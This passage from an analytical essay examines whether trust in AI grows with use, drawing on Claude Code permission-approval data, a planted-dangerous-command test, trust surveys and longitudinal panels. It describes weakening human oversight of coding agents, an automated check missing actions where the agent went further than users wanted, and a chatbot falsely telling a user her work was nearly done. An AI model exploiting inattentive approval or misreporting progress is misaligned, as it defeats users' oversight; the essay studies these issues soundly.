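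These figures may mean that people oversee the agent less as they get used to it. A user who has to approve every action gets a chance to stop each one, but with auto-approval she has to be watching at the right moment. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without stepping in, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic found that only 32% of interruptions were to give the agent missing technical context or correct it, while 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they give the agent context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

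Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible for software, because a programmer can test the finished code instead of checking every command. These tests would not count as interruptions, so the figures may miss much of the checking that experienced users do. But testing at the end can't prevent damage the agent does while it runs, such as deleting a database.

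Anthropic also mentions more ordinary explanations. New users had to approve each action by default, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people adjusting the product to their liking. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input.

Choosing between these readings requires knowing how often the agent was making a mistake when users interrupted it and how often it was when they didn't. For example, a new user's agent might make serious mistakes in 6 of 100 turns, and the user might interrupt it at 4 of them. If an experienced user sets harder tasks, her agent might make 20 such mistakes in 100 turns, and she might interrupt it at 8. The experienced user would then interrupt twice as often but catch only 40% of the mistakes, compared with 67% for the new user.

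### What a 97% approval rate means

People who have to approve many requests may stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Users were accepting 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts when Anthropic published that article, and 97% by August 2026, when it published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic accepts that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks such a high rate suggests many users approve them by reflex.

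Neither the share of advice that people accept nor the share of requests they approve shows, by itself, how well they judge. If 97% of requests are harmless, someone who approves 97% could be judging every request correctly. The table shows three hypothetical users who each get 1,000 requests.

| User | Dangerous requests | Dangerous requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate | Share of dangerous requests caught |
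|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request perfectly | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 30 | About 1 | About 29 | 97% | About 3% |
| Skims the requests | 10 | 5 | 25 | 97% | 50% |

In general, if a share *b* of requests are dangerous, and the user rejects a share *c* of those and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the approval rate is

1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*.

Oversight depends on *c*, the share of dangerous requests the user catches, and many values of *c* give the same approval rate. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have asked to do fewer things they objected to.

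The 97% also leaves out everything that users have stopped the agent from asking about. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the text instructions it runs on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had also written rules that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. These settings are better evidence of reduced checking than the approval rate, since they remove dangerous requests from view along with harmless ones. But they don't show whether a user trusts the agent or is just tired of approving requests.

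The rejection rate for plans is more informative, because it shows that users still judge some of what the agent proposes. If they had come to trust the agent more in everything, they would presumably have approved nearly all of its plans too. Habit fits this difference better, because permission prompts for commands look alike and come up many times a day. But users also have more reasons to reject a plan. A programmer may turn down a safe plan because she wants the work done differently, though she will seldom care how the agent lists the files in a folder. Users may therefore have been right to approve 97% of the commands and reject 39% of the plans.

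### One dangerous command among many

Measuring the share of dangerous requests that people catch requires knowing which requests are dangerous, so Anthropic planted one in each session. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

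Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. An automated check that Anthropic had built to replace the prompts blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that testers had approved and let through 6 that testers had rejected. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

This is much better evidence of poor checking than the approval rate. It also suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. The drop from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but people who learn from results might behave the same way. Someone who starts undecided and then sees 50 harmless requests would put the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1 in 52, or about 2%. She might reasonably decide that reading it is not worth the effort,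 even though one bad command could do harm that far outweighs the time she saves.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop comes from comparing different people rather than following the same people over time. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared. If it did not, the testers who got through 50 prompts beforehand may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Nobody asked the testers how much they trusted the agent.

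The testers also had little to lose, because the code was not theirs. Programmers might be more careful with their own files, in which case 13.6% is too low for ordinary use. They might also be less careful when nobody is evaluating them, or when they have other tasks, as the people in Parasuraman and colleagues' simulated flights did.

Anthropic published the test to support making the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. The company benefits if users accept this change because, by its own account, auto mode lets the agent work for longer without stopping. The test compared the check with people as they typically behave, and careful reviewers might do much better. In its earlier article, Anthropic found that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user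 wanted, and warned that it was no replacement for careful human review where mistakes could do serious damage.

Auto mode will also make future usage data harder to compare with the February figures, because people who start in auto mode have not chosen to turn off the prompts. When users had to turn them off themselves, that choice showed something about how they wanted to work.

### Who keeps using the system

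The rise in auto-approval from 20% to over 40% comes from comparing sessions at different levels of user experience, but most people who have had ten sessions never reach 750. Suppose that a tenth of new users are enthusiasts who auto-approve 45% of their sessions from the start, and that the rest auto-approve 17%. The average among new users is then about 20%. If only the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the average there will be 45%, even though nobody has started auto-approving more often.

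The users with the most sessions in Anthropic's data were unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day, weekends included. These people probably liked the agent more from the start than the average user did, and people whose agent had wrecked a project may have quit long before reaching that point. Anthropic says the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but a gradual loss of doubtful users would look much the same.

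New users can also change the overall figures. From October 2025 to January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic thinks the larger, more varied user base may be one reason for the drop.

The agent was also improving. Among Anthropic's staff, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Even users with well-calibrated trust would step in less often if the agent made fewer mistakes. Anthropic points out that the longest turns grew smoothly, whereas one would expect jumps at each new model release if ability alone were responsible. But the product changed between releases, and users may have given the agent more ambitious work.

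The car trials have the same problem to different degrees. The Teslas ran a dozen versions of the software during the study. The Volvos received updates only between groups, not during any group's month, so better software cannot explain why groups A and B became more distracted with Pilot Assist on.

Averages can also hide people who are changing in opposite directions. Researchers who followed 875 store managers over time found signs of a split between those who recognised what the AI could do and became more willing to hand tasks to it, and others who reduced its role. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers from people's choices which unobserved state they are in, such as high or low willingness to delegate, and how likely they are to move between states.

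The split among the managers fits better with learning from results than with exposure alone building trust. They kept judging the AI's performance and adjusted how much they delegated, whereas exposure alone would probably have made most of them more willing to delegate. Their willingness to delegate also affected how they judged the AI, so a difference in first impressions could grow. A manager who stops using the AI gets little new evidence about it, and may never find out whether her low opinion is wrong or the system has improved. Managers who were more willing to delegate tended to perform better, perhaps because the AI helped them, or because better managers saw sooner what it could do.

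## Studies that follow the same AI users over months

If doubtful users quit, researchers who compare new users with experienced ones may wrongly conclude that trust grows with use. They can avoid much of this problem by asking the same people the same questions several times over months, but few have done so. According to *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), much chatbot research has captured only immediate effects, and studies of longer periods have often relied on people's memories.

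### Comparing people with themselves

*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) analysed survey answers from 934 people and found that those who used AI more often also trusted it more (standardised coefficient of 0.31). But a survey taken once cannot show whether anyone's trust has changed. The table shows three hypothetical users who answer the same questions twice, two months apart.

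| User | Days of use per week | Trust out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, then 2 | 3.0, then 2.8 |
| B | 3, then 4 | 3.5, then 3.3 |
| C | 5, then 6 | 4.0, then 3.8 |

In both surveys, the heaviest user had the most trust and the lightest user had the least. But by the second survey, all three used the assistant more and trusted it less. A researcher who ran only one of the surveys would find that heavier users had more trust, and might conclude that use builds trust. The differences between the three users could instead come from a lasting trait, such as a general tendency to trust machines, that makes a person both use AI more and rate it as more trustworthy.

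Within-person analysis removes these lasting differences by comparing each person with her own average. If researchers have at least three rounds of answers, they can also test whether a rise in use comes before a rise in trust or after it. One common method is the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which consists of two equations:

trust in the next round = *a* × trust now + *b* × use now + error

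use in the next round = *c* × use now + *d* × trust now + error

Here "trust" and "use" mean how far a person's trust and use are above or below their own average. If *b* is positive, people who use an assistant more than usual tend to trust it more than usual in the next round, even after accounting for their current trust. If *d* is positive, higher-than-usual trust tends to come before higher-than-usual use. *b* and *d* can both be positive.

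Suppose the bookkeeper normally uses her chatbot four days a week and rates her trust in it at 3.5. In March, she uses it six days a week, but her trust is still 3.5. If *b* is 0.1, the model predicts her trust in May will be 3.5 + 0.1 × 2, or 3.7. An older version of the model doesn't compare people with their own averages, so its estimates can combine changes within each person and lasting differences between people.

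Even a clearly positive *b* would not show that exposure builds trust, because the bookkeeper's two extra days a week also gave her more answers to learn from. Or a better version of the chatbot could have made her use it more in March and trust it more by May. The survey rounds may also be too far apart. The drivers who tried adaptive cruise control reached a stable level of trust after about three and a half hours at the wheel, so surveys two months apart would have missed the whole change.

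### Six surveys of the same Americans

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, surveyed a group of Americans six times between September 2024 and July 2025, about every two months. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025), a draft description of the data, reports that the first round included 1,007 people, about three-quarters of whom already used AI. The measures in IWM's *Database API Reference* include how often people used AI, how much they trusted their favourite AI system, how creepy they found it, and how comfortable they were handing tasks to AI.

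In Luther and Sarigül's *From Tools to Companions?*, people increasingly saw AI as a tool, although the researchers had expected them to see it more as a social actor. Their intention to use AI started high and then declined, with a small upturn. In the five-day DeepMind trial, by contrast, people felt closer to a chatbot and rated it more highly as the days went by. The decline in intention counts somewhat against the familiarity explanation, since people who grow to like something through contact should become keener to use it. But a rating that starts high has more room to fall than to rise, and people can plan to use a system less without trusting it less.

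Chat logs suggest a different trend. *Bowling with ChatGPT* examined 825,000 interactions from ChatGPT histories donated by 300 users. Over time, these users treated ChatGPT as a companion more often and told it more about themselves. The IWM survey made people choose between "tool" and "social actor", so someone who discusses her health with a chatbot every evening could still call it a tool. The two groups may also have used AI differently.

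It is less clear whether people became less willing to hand tasks to AI. *Navigating the evolving landscape of human reliance on generative AI*, an article summary from the podcast network WRKdefined, describes a six-wave study of over 1,000 Americans, apparently the same panel. According to the summary, willingness to delegate declined, especially for personal tasks, while delegation of professional writing stayed fairly stable. It attributes this to calibration rather than habit.

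That account of a fall in willingness to delegate is second-hand, and the researchers' own abstracts do not confirm it. Luther and Kimmerle's *Handing over the Pen?* analysed delegation of writing tasks in the first round only, so it could not detect a decline. It found that people who considered AI more trustworthy were more willing to let it write for them. The abstract of Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* covers all six rounds but describes only the planned tests, not their results.

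The question needs within-person analyses like Ehrhardt's, which test whether people who find their AI more useful or less creepy than usual trust it more in the next round, and whether changes in trust predict changes in willingness to delegate. Ehrhardt also planned to test whether losing trust has a larger effect than gaining it. But none of the tests in the abstract examines whether using AI more often leads to more trust, even though the panel recorded use and trust in every round. The researchers could still run that test, and IWM's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* lists several analyses as in progress.

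Ehrhardt has since completed a doctoral thesis based on several studies. According to IWM's *When and how do we decide to use AI?* (2026), the thesis found that whether people delegate tasks to AI depends more on their general willingness to transfer responsibility to a machine than on their trust in AI. People also preferred AI to human experts in some situations, even though they often thought it less trustworthy. An increase in delegation would therefore be poor evidence that trust had increased.

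One published analysis of the panel, Klein and Utz's *Tool or social actor?* (2026), does compare people with themselves. It studied how credible people found AI over four rounds, beginning with 617 people and ending with 485. Within each round, whether people saw AI as a tool or a social actor was linked to how credible they found it, and the link seemed to work through how much they enjoyed using it and how intelligent they thought it was. Klein and Utz found no support for this chain when they tested it within individuals over time.

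This matters for the familiarity explanation, which depends on liking turning into trust. Enjoyment is close to liking, and credibility is close to trust in what a system tells its users. The within-person test showed no sign that enjoying AI led people to believe it more over the months of the study, although a one-off survey would have suggested that it does. The test could have missed a small effect, because most people probably changed little from one round to the next. Klein and Utz also did not analyse how often people used AI.

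### Who stopped answering

Roughly half the original panel or more had left within ten months. Henestrosa's draft gives the number of people in each round as 1,007, 768, 658, 611, 564 and 514. Ehrhardt gives 434 for the last round, perhaps because he left out people with missing answers. IWM told people in its *AI Trends Wave5 Survey* that they were invited because they had taken part in the previous four surveys, so anyone who had missed one was apparently not asked back.

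The proportion of AI users stayed at 76% or 77% throughout, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that users were no more likely to stay than non-users. But the proportion would also have stayed the same if users had left the panel while some of the remaining non-users took up AI. It also doesn't show whether the users who left trusted AI less than those who stayed.

Suppose 100 users all start with a trust rating of 4. Two months later, 60 still give a 4, but the other 40 have had bad experiences and would now give a 2. The true average is then 3.2. If half of the disappointed users ignore the second survey, the researchers will see an average of 3.5. Comparing each user's first and second ratings does not solve this, since those who skipped the second survey have no second rating. The average fall would still appear to be 0.5 points instead of 0.8.

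The panel's trust measure creates a similar problem even among people who kept answering. Only current users rated their trust in a favourite AI system. Someone who gave up AI after it misled them could stay in the panel but would no longer give a trust rating. If they switched to another chatbot, they would rate that one instead. Average trust could therefore stay high while people lost trust in particular products, unless researchers accounted for who had quit or switched.

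### Ten days with a coding assistant

A shorter study followed people who could easily tell whether an AI's work was good. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 computer science students before and after a lecture on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and again after a 10-day project in which the students used Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

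After the lecture, 49% of students said their trust had increased and 17% said it had decreased. The project divided them much more evenly, with 39% saying their trust had increased since the project began and 37% saying it had decreased. These later figures cover only the change during the project, so they don't mean that most of the early gains had disappeared. Of the 35 students whose trust rose after the lecture, 40% said it fell during the project.

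The lecture figures partly reflect teaching. Students worked on a task with Copilot for only about 13 minutes, and the instructor spent longer than that explaining and demonstrating it. The demonstrations deliberately included mistakes. About half the students had already used Copilot before the lecture.

The students also rated their agreement with six statements in each survey, including these four.

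| Statement, paraphrased (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Before the lecture | After the lecture | After the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, I trust Copilot | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
| I believe its output even when I'm not certain it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I understand it well enough to know what it will do next time | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |

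Students' confidence that they could predict what Copilot would do rose by far the most. Their overall trust rose only slightly, and neither step of that rise was statistically significant. The second statement comes closest to measuring trust without a judgment of reliability, and agreement with it barely changed. Students who understand a tool better may expect its mistakes as well as its successes, so being able to predict it doesn't necessarily make them trust it more.

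The students' explanations are consistent with basing trust on Copilot's results. Among those whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code. Among those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code, and 54% said that Copilot needs a competent programmer, for example to find the right file when it could not. Some of the students whose trust stayed the same said Copilot had performed as they expected. All the students had used the same product for the same project, so exposure alone would not explain why so many students' trust changed in opposite directions.

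A student can run the new feature and see whether it works, which the bookkeeper can't do with a tax rule. The study therefore shows how trust changes when mistakes are easy to find. It had no comparison group without Copilot, and 10 days is a short time for a habit to form.

### When feelings come before judgments

Trust might also begin as a calculation and later depend more on feeling. Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI* by surveying American employees three times. They distinguished three forms of trust that earlier researchers had used to describe relationships between people. Calculative trust comes from weighing the benefits of relying on someone against the risks. Cognitive trust comes from beliefs about how competent and dependable that person is, and affective trust comes from an emotional bond.

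Employees with more calculative trust in AI later had more cognitive trust, and those with more cognitive trust later had more affective trust. The influence also seemed to run the other way, with affective trust predicting later cognitive trust and cognitive trust predicting later calculative trust. If this is right, a user who has grown attached to an assistant may come to think it more competent partly because of the attachment. That would be one way for trust to come before a judgment of reliability, even if the attachment began with a sensible calculation.

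Calculative trust also predicted critical thinking about AI, but cognitive and affective trust did not. The bookkeeper might think critically about the chatbot while deciding whether it is worth using, and stop once she feels she knows it.

Yamamoto and colleagues call their method a cross-lagged panel model. If they used the older version, some of the links they report could simply reflect that some employees were more positive about AI in every way. The links are also between forms of trust, not between trust and use, so they can't show whether employees who used AI more often moved through the sequence faster.

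### What regular users say about habit and failure

Interviews can help explain the changes that surveys measure. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people who used chatbots at least weekly for emotional support. Participants kept diaries for two weeks and then gave interviews. One participant, whom the researchers call Leigh, had used a chatbot this way for six months. Leigh described picking up the phone and starting a conversation without really thinking about it, and said it now "kind of happens automatically".

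This closely resembles the statements psychologists use to measure how automatic a behaviour is. But Leigh was describing only how a conversation started, and most participants said they judged for themselves whether the chatbot's responses were valid. The interviews can't show how carefully they did so.

Participants described habit as following trust. Eleven said they had come to trust the AI more by confirming that its information was credible, for instance because it agreed with what a doctor had said. Seventeen described learning to shape its responses through instructions and feedback. Habitual use came later, and 11 participants described using AI more often, or feeling closer to it, as their trust grew. These accounts correspond to a positive *d* in the two equations, with trust leading to use.

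They could be misremembering the order, since self-perception might lead people with a habit to assume they had trusted the chatbot first. There is also some evidence that contact comes before preference. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. Participants chose immediately after the conversation, so the effect may not last, and preferring to confide in an AI is different from believing its advice is sound.

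Regular users can also keep using an AI assistant after it fails them seriously. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews, and home and office visits. One American business owner asked a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much in the rest of her life.

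An AI assistant gave a medical student in the same study investment advice that included an invented figure, which he noticed only after a long exchange. He laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." He kept using AI, like the students who relied on it without trusting it.

The habit explanation predicts that people will keep using a system after it fails, but these users gave reasons other than habit for doing so. They said that AI helped them finish tasks, think clearly or manage their feelings, and that these gains outweighed the errors. This is closer to the calculation Yamamoto and colleagues describe than to acting without thought. However, people who act out of habit may also give good reasons when an interviewer asks for them.

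The researchers recruited only daily AI users, so their finding that failures did not greatly change how people used AI applies to those who had kept using it and felt they had gained from it. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Google, which sells its own chatbot.

Self-reports are good evidence of what people think they are doing and which reasons matter to them, but weaker evidence of what they fail to notice. For example, a bookkeeper could report that she opens an AI chat window without thinking, but she might not know how many errors she has pasted from it into her letters.

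### Habit, trust and accuracy in the same people

To learn whether such errors increase with use, researchers have to test people as well as question them. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, a pilot study at a German university. Over about six months, students and staff answered three surveys that included four maths problems. They reported whether they would consult ChatGPT on each problem. Those who used it also said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

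Daily use of AI rose from 52% in the first survey to 96% in the third. On harder problems, people made more mistakes and were less confident that they could prove an answer correct. In the third survey, 48% solved the most complex problem, but many more believed they had. If people use AI more while remaining unable to check it on hard problems, their trust could stop matching its accuracy.

But the samples were tiny, with 21 people in the first survey, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. The number of daily users rose from 11 to 22, but some people left and others joined between surveys, so the university may have gained a few keen users rather than turned occasional users into daily ones. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests and call their results exploratory. The study also had no group that used AI less, so it can't show that use changed anyone's confidence.

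None of these studies reports habit strength, trust and the accuracy of the AI's answers for the same people over time. The IWM panel recorded trust and frequency of use, but frequency is a poor measure of habit. The Copilot students described correct and incorrect code, but nobody counted how much of each they had seen. A future panel could measure all three by including the four automaticity statements and a few AI answers known to be right or wrong in every round. Researchers would then record which answers people accept.

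## Surveys that compare heavy and light users

Surveys taken only once by each person are cheap and can include thousands of people, but they can't show how an individual's trust changes. In these surveys, frequent users of AI often trust it more than occasional users do. Researchers can repeat a survey with new people each year to see whether average trust changes. AI use has spread quickly since 2024, but there is little sign that average trust has risen, and trust has fallen among software developers.

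### Frequent users report more trust

*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* reports that people whose trust was one standard deviation above average used AI about 0.31 standard deviations more often than similar people of average trust, and for a wider range of purposes (0.18). Trust was much more closely linked to how people rated their own AI literacy (0.69). After adjusting for age, education and similar differences, trust accounted for about 45% of the variation in self-rated literacy but only about 9% of the variation in frequency of use. Many frequent users must therefore have had little trust in AI, and many occasional users must have had a lot.

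For *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of whom studied computer science. Those who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 for the rest. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less than those who did not or were unsure (3.06 against 3.35). Trust was almost the same among students who were more familiar with language models (3.21) and those who were less familiar (3.25).

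The pattern was the same when the researchers analysed all three factors together. Frequent users had about three times the odds of giving a higher trust rating, and students who said they understood the technology had about 60% lower odds. Familiarity still had no significant effect. This counts slightly against the idea that people trust AI because they are used to it. But the students rated their familiarity with language models in general, which someone can gain by reading about them.

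Bouyzourn and Birch conclude that frequent use "increased trust", but a single survey cannot show this. Their four interviews provide more detail about how trust changed. One student came to trust ChatGPT more as he checked its answers and found them right or nearly right. Another had begun to trust it for gathering information, then looked up its references and found that some did not exist. Both described learning from results, and further use reduced the second student's trust.

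### How the same gap appears when nobody's trust changes

Suppose 500 people trust AI and 500 distrust it, and nothing changes their minds. Those who trust it are keener to use it, so 60% of them use it daily, compared with 20% of those who distrust it.

| | Use AI daily | Use it less or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Distrusting | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Share who are trusting | 75% | 33% | 50% |

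Even if using AI had no effect on anyone's trust, a survey could find that 75% of daily users trust it, compared with 33% of everyone else. The correlation between trust and daily use would then be 0.41. With a smaller difference in use, such as 55% of trusting people and 25% of distrusting people using AI daily, the correlation would be 0.31, about the same as the coefficient in the Chinese survey.

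The table could equally describe a population in which use does build trust. Suppose that only a third of the 1,000 people trust AI at first, and that 400 people picked at random start using it every day. About 133 of them already trust it. If daily use leads another 167 to trust it, the survey will again show that 300 of the 400 daily users and 200 of the other 600 trust AI. Surveying a million people instead of a thousand would make the percentages more precise but would not show which of the two histories is correct. Researchers would need to know whether people trusted AI before they started using it, or to assign daily use at random.

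### Reverse causation

People who already trust AI assistants may be more likely to use them. Researchers looking for an effect of use on trust call this reverse causation, and it probably explains part of the gap in trust between heavy and light users. In a 2026 international survey described in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The institute, which studies journalism at the University of Oxford, treats trust as one factor that determines whether people start using chatbots for news. Gottfried and colleagues also asked Americans who never use chatbots why they don't. Lack of interest was the most common major reason, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy.

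People who do use AI, though, seem to be drawn more by speed and ease than by trust. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a later Reuters Institute survey in nine countries, in which 64% gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, while only 21% said that AI gave them more reliable information than other sources. Trust may instead be a minimum requirement. The bookkeeper might use a chatbot because it is quick, but she probably would not have started if she had expected half its tax answers to be wrong.

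Cause can be hard to establish even when a survey asks whether people check answers. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025), in *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, asked people in six countries about the AI-written answers that now appear above search results. Of those who trusted these answers, 46% said they always or often clicked through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. People who already trust the answers may click to read more, or people who click may come to trust the answers because they find that the sources support them. Trust would follow evidence of accuracy only in the second case, but either case could produce these percentages.

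### Better results for skilled users

Frequent users may also trust AI more because it works better for them. Someone who writes clear questions and knows which tasks suit an assistant will get more right answers, and so has good reason to trust it and use it often.

The choice of task alone could create a large difference in trust. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time when it writes short pieces of code and 50% of the time when it supplies references. One student asks for code in 80 of every 100 requests and for references in the other 20, so 86 of the answers are right. Another asks for code 20 times and references 80 times, and gets 59 right answers. If both judge the assistant's reliability perfectly, the first will trust it more and will probably use it more, even though habit has made neither student more trusting. The students in Edinburgh trusted ChatGPT most for coding and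 summarising, and little for citations.

The strong link between trust and self-rated literacy in the Chinese survey would fit this explanation if people who think they are good with AI really do get better results, but they may be wrong about their skill. Tests of knowledge seem to show a different pattern. According to the online reading notes in fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), the later Reuters Institute survey tested AI literacy with 52 true-or-false statements. After the researchers controlled for awareness of AI, people who scored higher used and trusted it slightly less, mainly because they knew more about its limitations.

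The negative effect of understanding in the Edinburgh survey is consistent with this, although the students rated their own understanding. Knowing how to get useful work out of an assistant is different from knowing how it can go wrong, and the two could affect trust in opposite directions. A survey that combines them in a single literacy score would hide this difference.

### Answers from the same questionnaire

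Common-method bias is a correlation that arises because researchers measured two things in the same way, usually by asking the same person in one sitting. Some people tend to agree with any statement they read, and some are in a good mood when they answer. Others want to seem consistent, so after describing themselves as capable AI users, they also say they trust AI.

If such habits of answering account for 30% of the variation in each of two ratings, the ratings will correlate at 0.30 even when what they are meant to measure is unrelated. The problem is likely to be worse for trust and self-rated literacy, which are both opinions, than for trust and frequency of use, since frequency is closer to a matter of fact. That may be one reason the Chinese survey found a coefficient of 0.69 for literacy and only 0.31 for frequency. It can't fully explain results like these, because in Edinburgh higher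 self-rated understanding was associated with lower trust.

One of the ten trust statements in the Chinese survey is that the tools perform in a stable and consistent way, which is already a judgment of reliability. Three others say that the person would trust AI more if it explained how it works, explained its answers or gave its sources. Someone who distrusts AI could agree strongly with all three. When the researchers entered the three parts of the scale into one model, higher scores on these conditional statements went with less frequent use. The overall coefficient of 0.31 therefore combines parts of the scale that relate to use in different ways.

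Usage logs, literacy tests and records of whether people accept advice would reduce these problems. But even perfect measures, taken only once, would not show which of the two histories the 1,000 people had.

### A curve instead of a straight line

A single coefficient also assumes that each step up in experience goes with the same change in trust. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found a more complicated pattern in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which examined who would show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system too readily. In their experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst.

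People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

With a curve like this, a survey's findings depend on whom it includes. Comparing complete beginners with people who have tried AI a few times would show reliance rising with experience, while comparing fairly experienced users with experts might show no rise. The Chinese survey left out people who had never heard of generative AI, and the Edinburgh sample was largely computer scientists, so each covered only part of the range.

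The experiment measured what people did with advice, which is an advantage over asking them to rate their trust. But Horowitz and Kahn could randomise only the advice, not people's prior experience with AI. People who know a lot about AI differ from beginners in education, occupation and much else, so the curve doesn't show that any individual would move along it by using AI more. Horowitz and Kahn's measure of people's background also covered both knowledge and use, and the Edinburgh results suggest that these can have opposite effects.

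### Use has spread faster than trust

If use builds trust, we might expect average trust to have risen as millions of people started using AI. Simon and colleagues found that, on average across six countries, the share of people who used a standalone AI system such as ChatGPT every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Simon reports that it had reached 51% in the same countries by 2026.

The Reuters Institute's published figures on trust are not comparable from year to year. In 2025, 29% of all respondents said they trusted ChatGPT, while 27% had never heard of it. In 2026, 75% of people who had used AI to answer factual questions said they trusted the answers. The 2026 figure leaves out everyone who avoids AI because they distrust it, and it measures trust in answers that people chose to ask for rather than in a brand.

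Software developers have answered more comparable questions. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 49,000 developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, and ADTmag (2026) reports that 47% used them daily. But the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell, from 40% to 29% according to ADTmag, or from 43% to 33% according to Rowe (2025) in *Survey*. The share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

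The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found a similar contrast in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two-thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. In 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, people had become less trusting and more worried as use increased. People may have understood the question differently in the two surveys. In 2022 many probably thought of AI as something that recommended films or recognised faces, while by 2025 they were more likely to think of a chatbot.

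### What a falling average can hide

Rowe writes that a growing number of developers trust AI less "as their experience with it grows". That may be true, but a fall in average trust doesn't establish it, because each year's survey includes different people. The fall also doesn't show that use has no positive effect on trust.

New users can lower average trust even if no individual's trust falls. Suppose 100 early users rate their trust at 3.8 out of 5, and a year of use raises it to 4.0. Meanwhile, 100 people who are more sceptical start using AI and rate their trust at 2.8. Average trust among users falls from 3.8 to 3.4.

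In the developer survey, newcomers probably account for only part of the fall in trust. Of every 100 developers, 76 used AI or planned to in 2024. If 40% of those trusted its accuracy, that makes about 30 people. Adding eight newcomers, none of whom trusts it, would leave 30 out of 84, or 36%, still well above 29%. If the questions about trust and use cover the same people, either some developers lost trust or the 2025 survey reached a more sceptical group. Losing trust would be understandable, since the developers' most common complaint was about answers that were almost right.

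An event that changes everyone's trust can also outweigh the effect of use. In the next example, 40% of people start using an assistant daily. Daily use raises a person's trust by 0.2 points, but news reports about serious AI errors lower everyone's trust by 0.4 points.

| | Trust before | Effect of use | Effect of the news | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New daily users (40%) | 3.5 | +0.2 | −0.4 | 3.3 |
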